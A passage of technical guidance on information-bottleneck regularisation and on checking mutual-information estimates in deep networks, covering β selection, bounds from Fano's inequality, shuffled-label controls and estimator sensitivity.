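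Training on a quantity can also make it less useful as a measurement. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) used binned estimates of feature compression to predict which networks would generalise well on a toy clustering task. The predictions were reasonable for networks trained without a bottleneck penalty, but much worse for networks trained with one.

For a regulariser, the value matters less than what the model does:

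- Choose β on a held-out domain, by leave-one-domain-out validation. The candidates should span several powers of ten and include zero. This can't expose a shortcut that works in every source domain, such as colour in the digits with flipped labels.
- Record the rate as well as β. At β = 0.005, Tavakoli and Bose's two pooled models differed by 7.5 nats.
- If the aim is to remove domain information, train a fresh probe for the domain on the frozen features and test it on new images. Try more than one architecture, and give every domain the same class proportions. Elazar and Goldberg balanced their data in this way because a classifier could otherwise predict gender from sentiment alone. Even then, a failed probe doesn't prove that the information is gone.

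A number that someone will report as mutual information needs stricter checks:

- Compare it with known limits. With C classes, I(Z;Y) can't exceed ln C, and accuracy also sets a minimum. If a classifier gets 97% right on ten equally common classes, Fano's inequality puts I(Z;Y) between 2.10 and 2.30 nats. Values below zero are impossible too. Tavakoli and Bose's estimate of the label information lost on CIFAR-10 was −0.001 nats, because it is the difference between two upper bounds.
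- Shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including the training of any critic. The result should be close to zero, and its spread over several shuffles shows how large a value can arise by chance. Subtracting the shuffled value can overcorrect, as the histogram examples showed.
- Vary the batch size. If the estimate rises with the logarithm of the batch size, it is probably following InfoNCE's ceiling.
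- Vary the number of samples, as in the protocol of Abdelaleem and colleagues. In their noisy networks, Goldfeld and colleagues would have needed 4 billion samples to guarantee an error below about 0.8 nats. They used 4 million after checking that more samples did not change the result.
- Change the bins or the critic. If the conclusion changes as well, as it did for the ReLU networks, it depends on the estimator.
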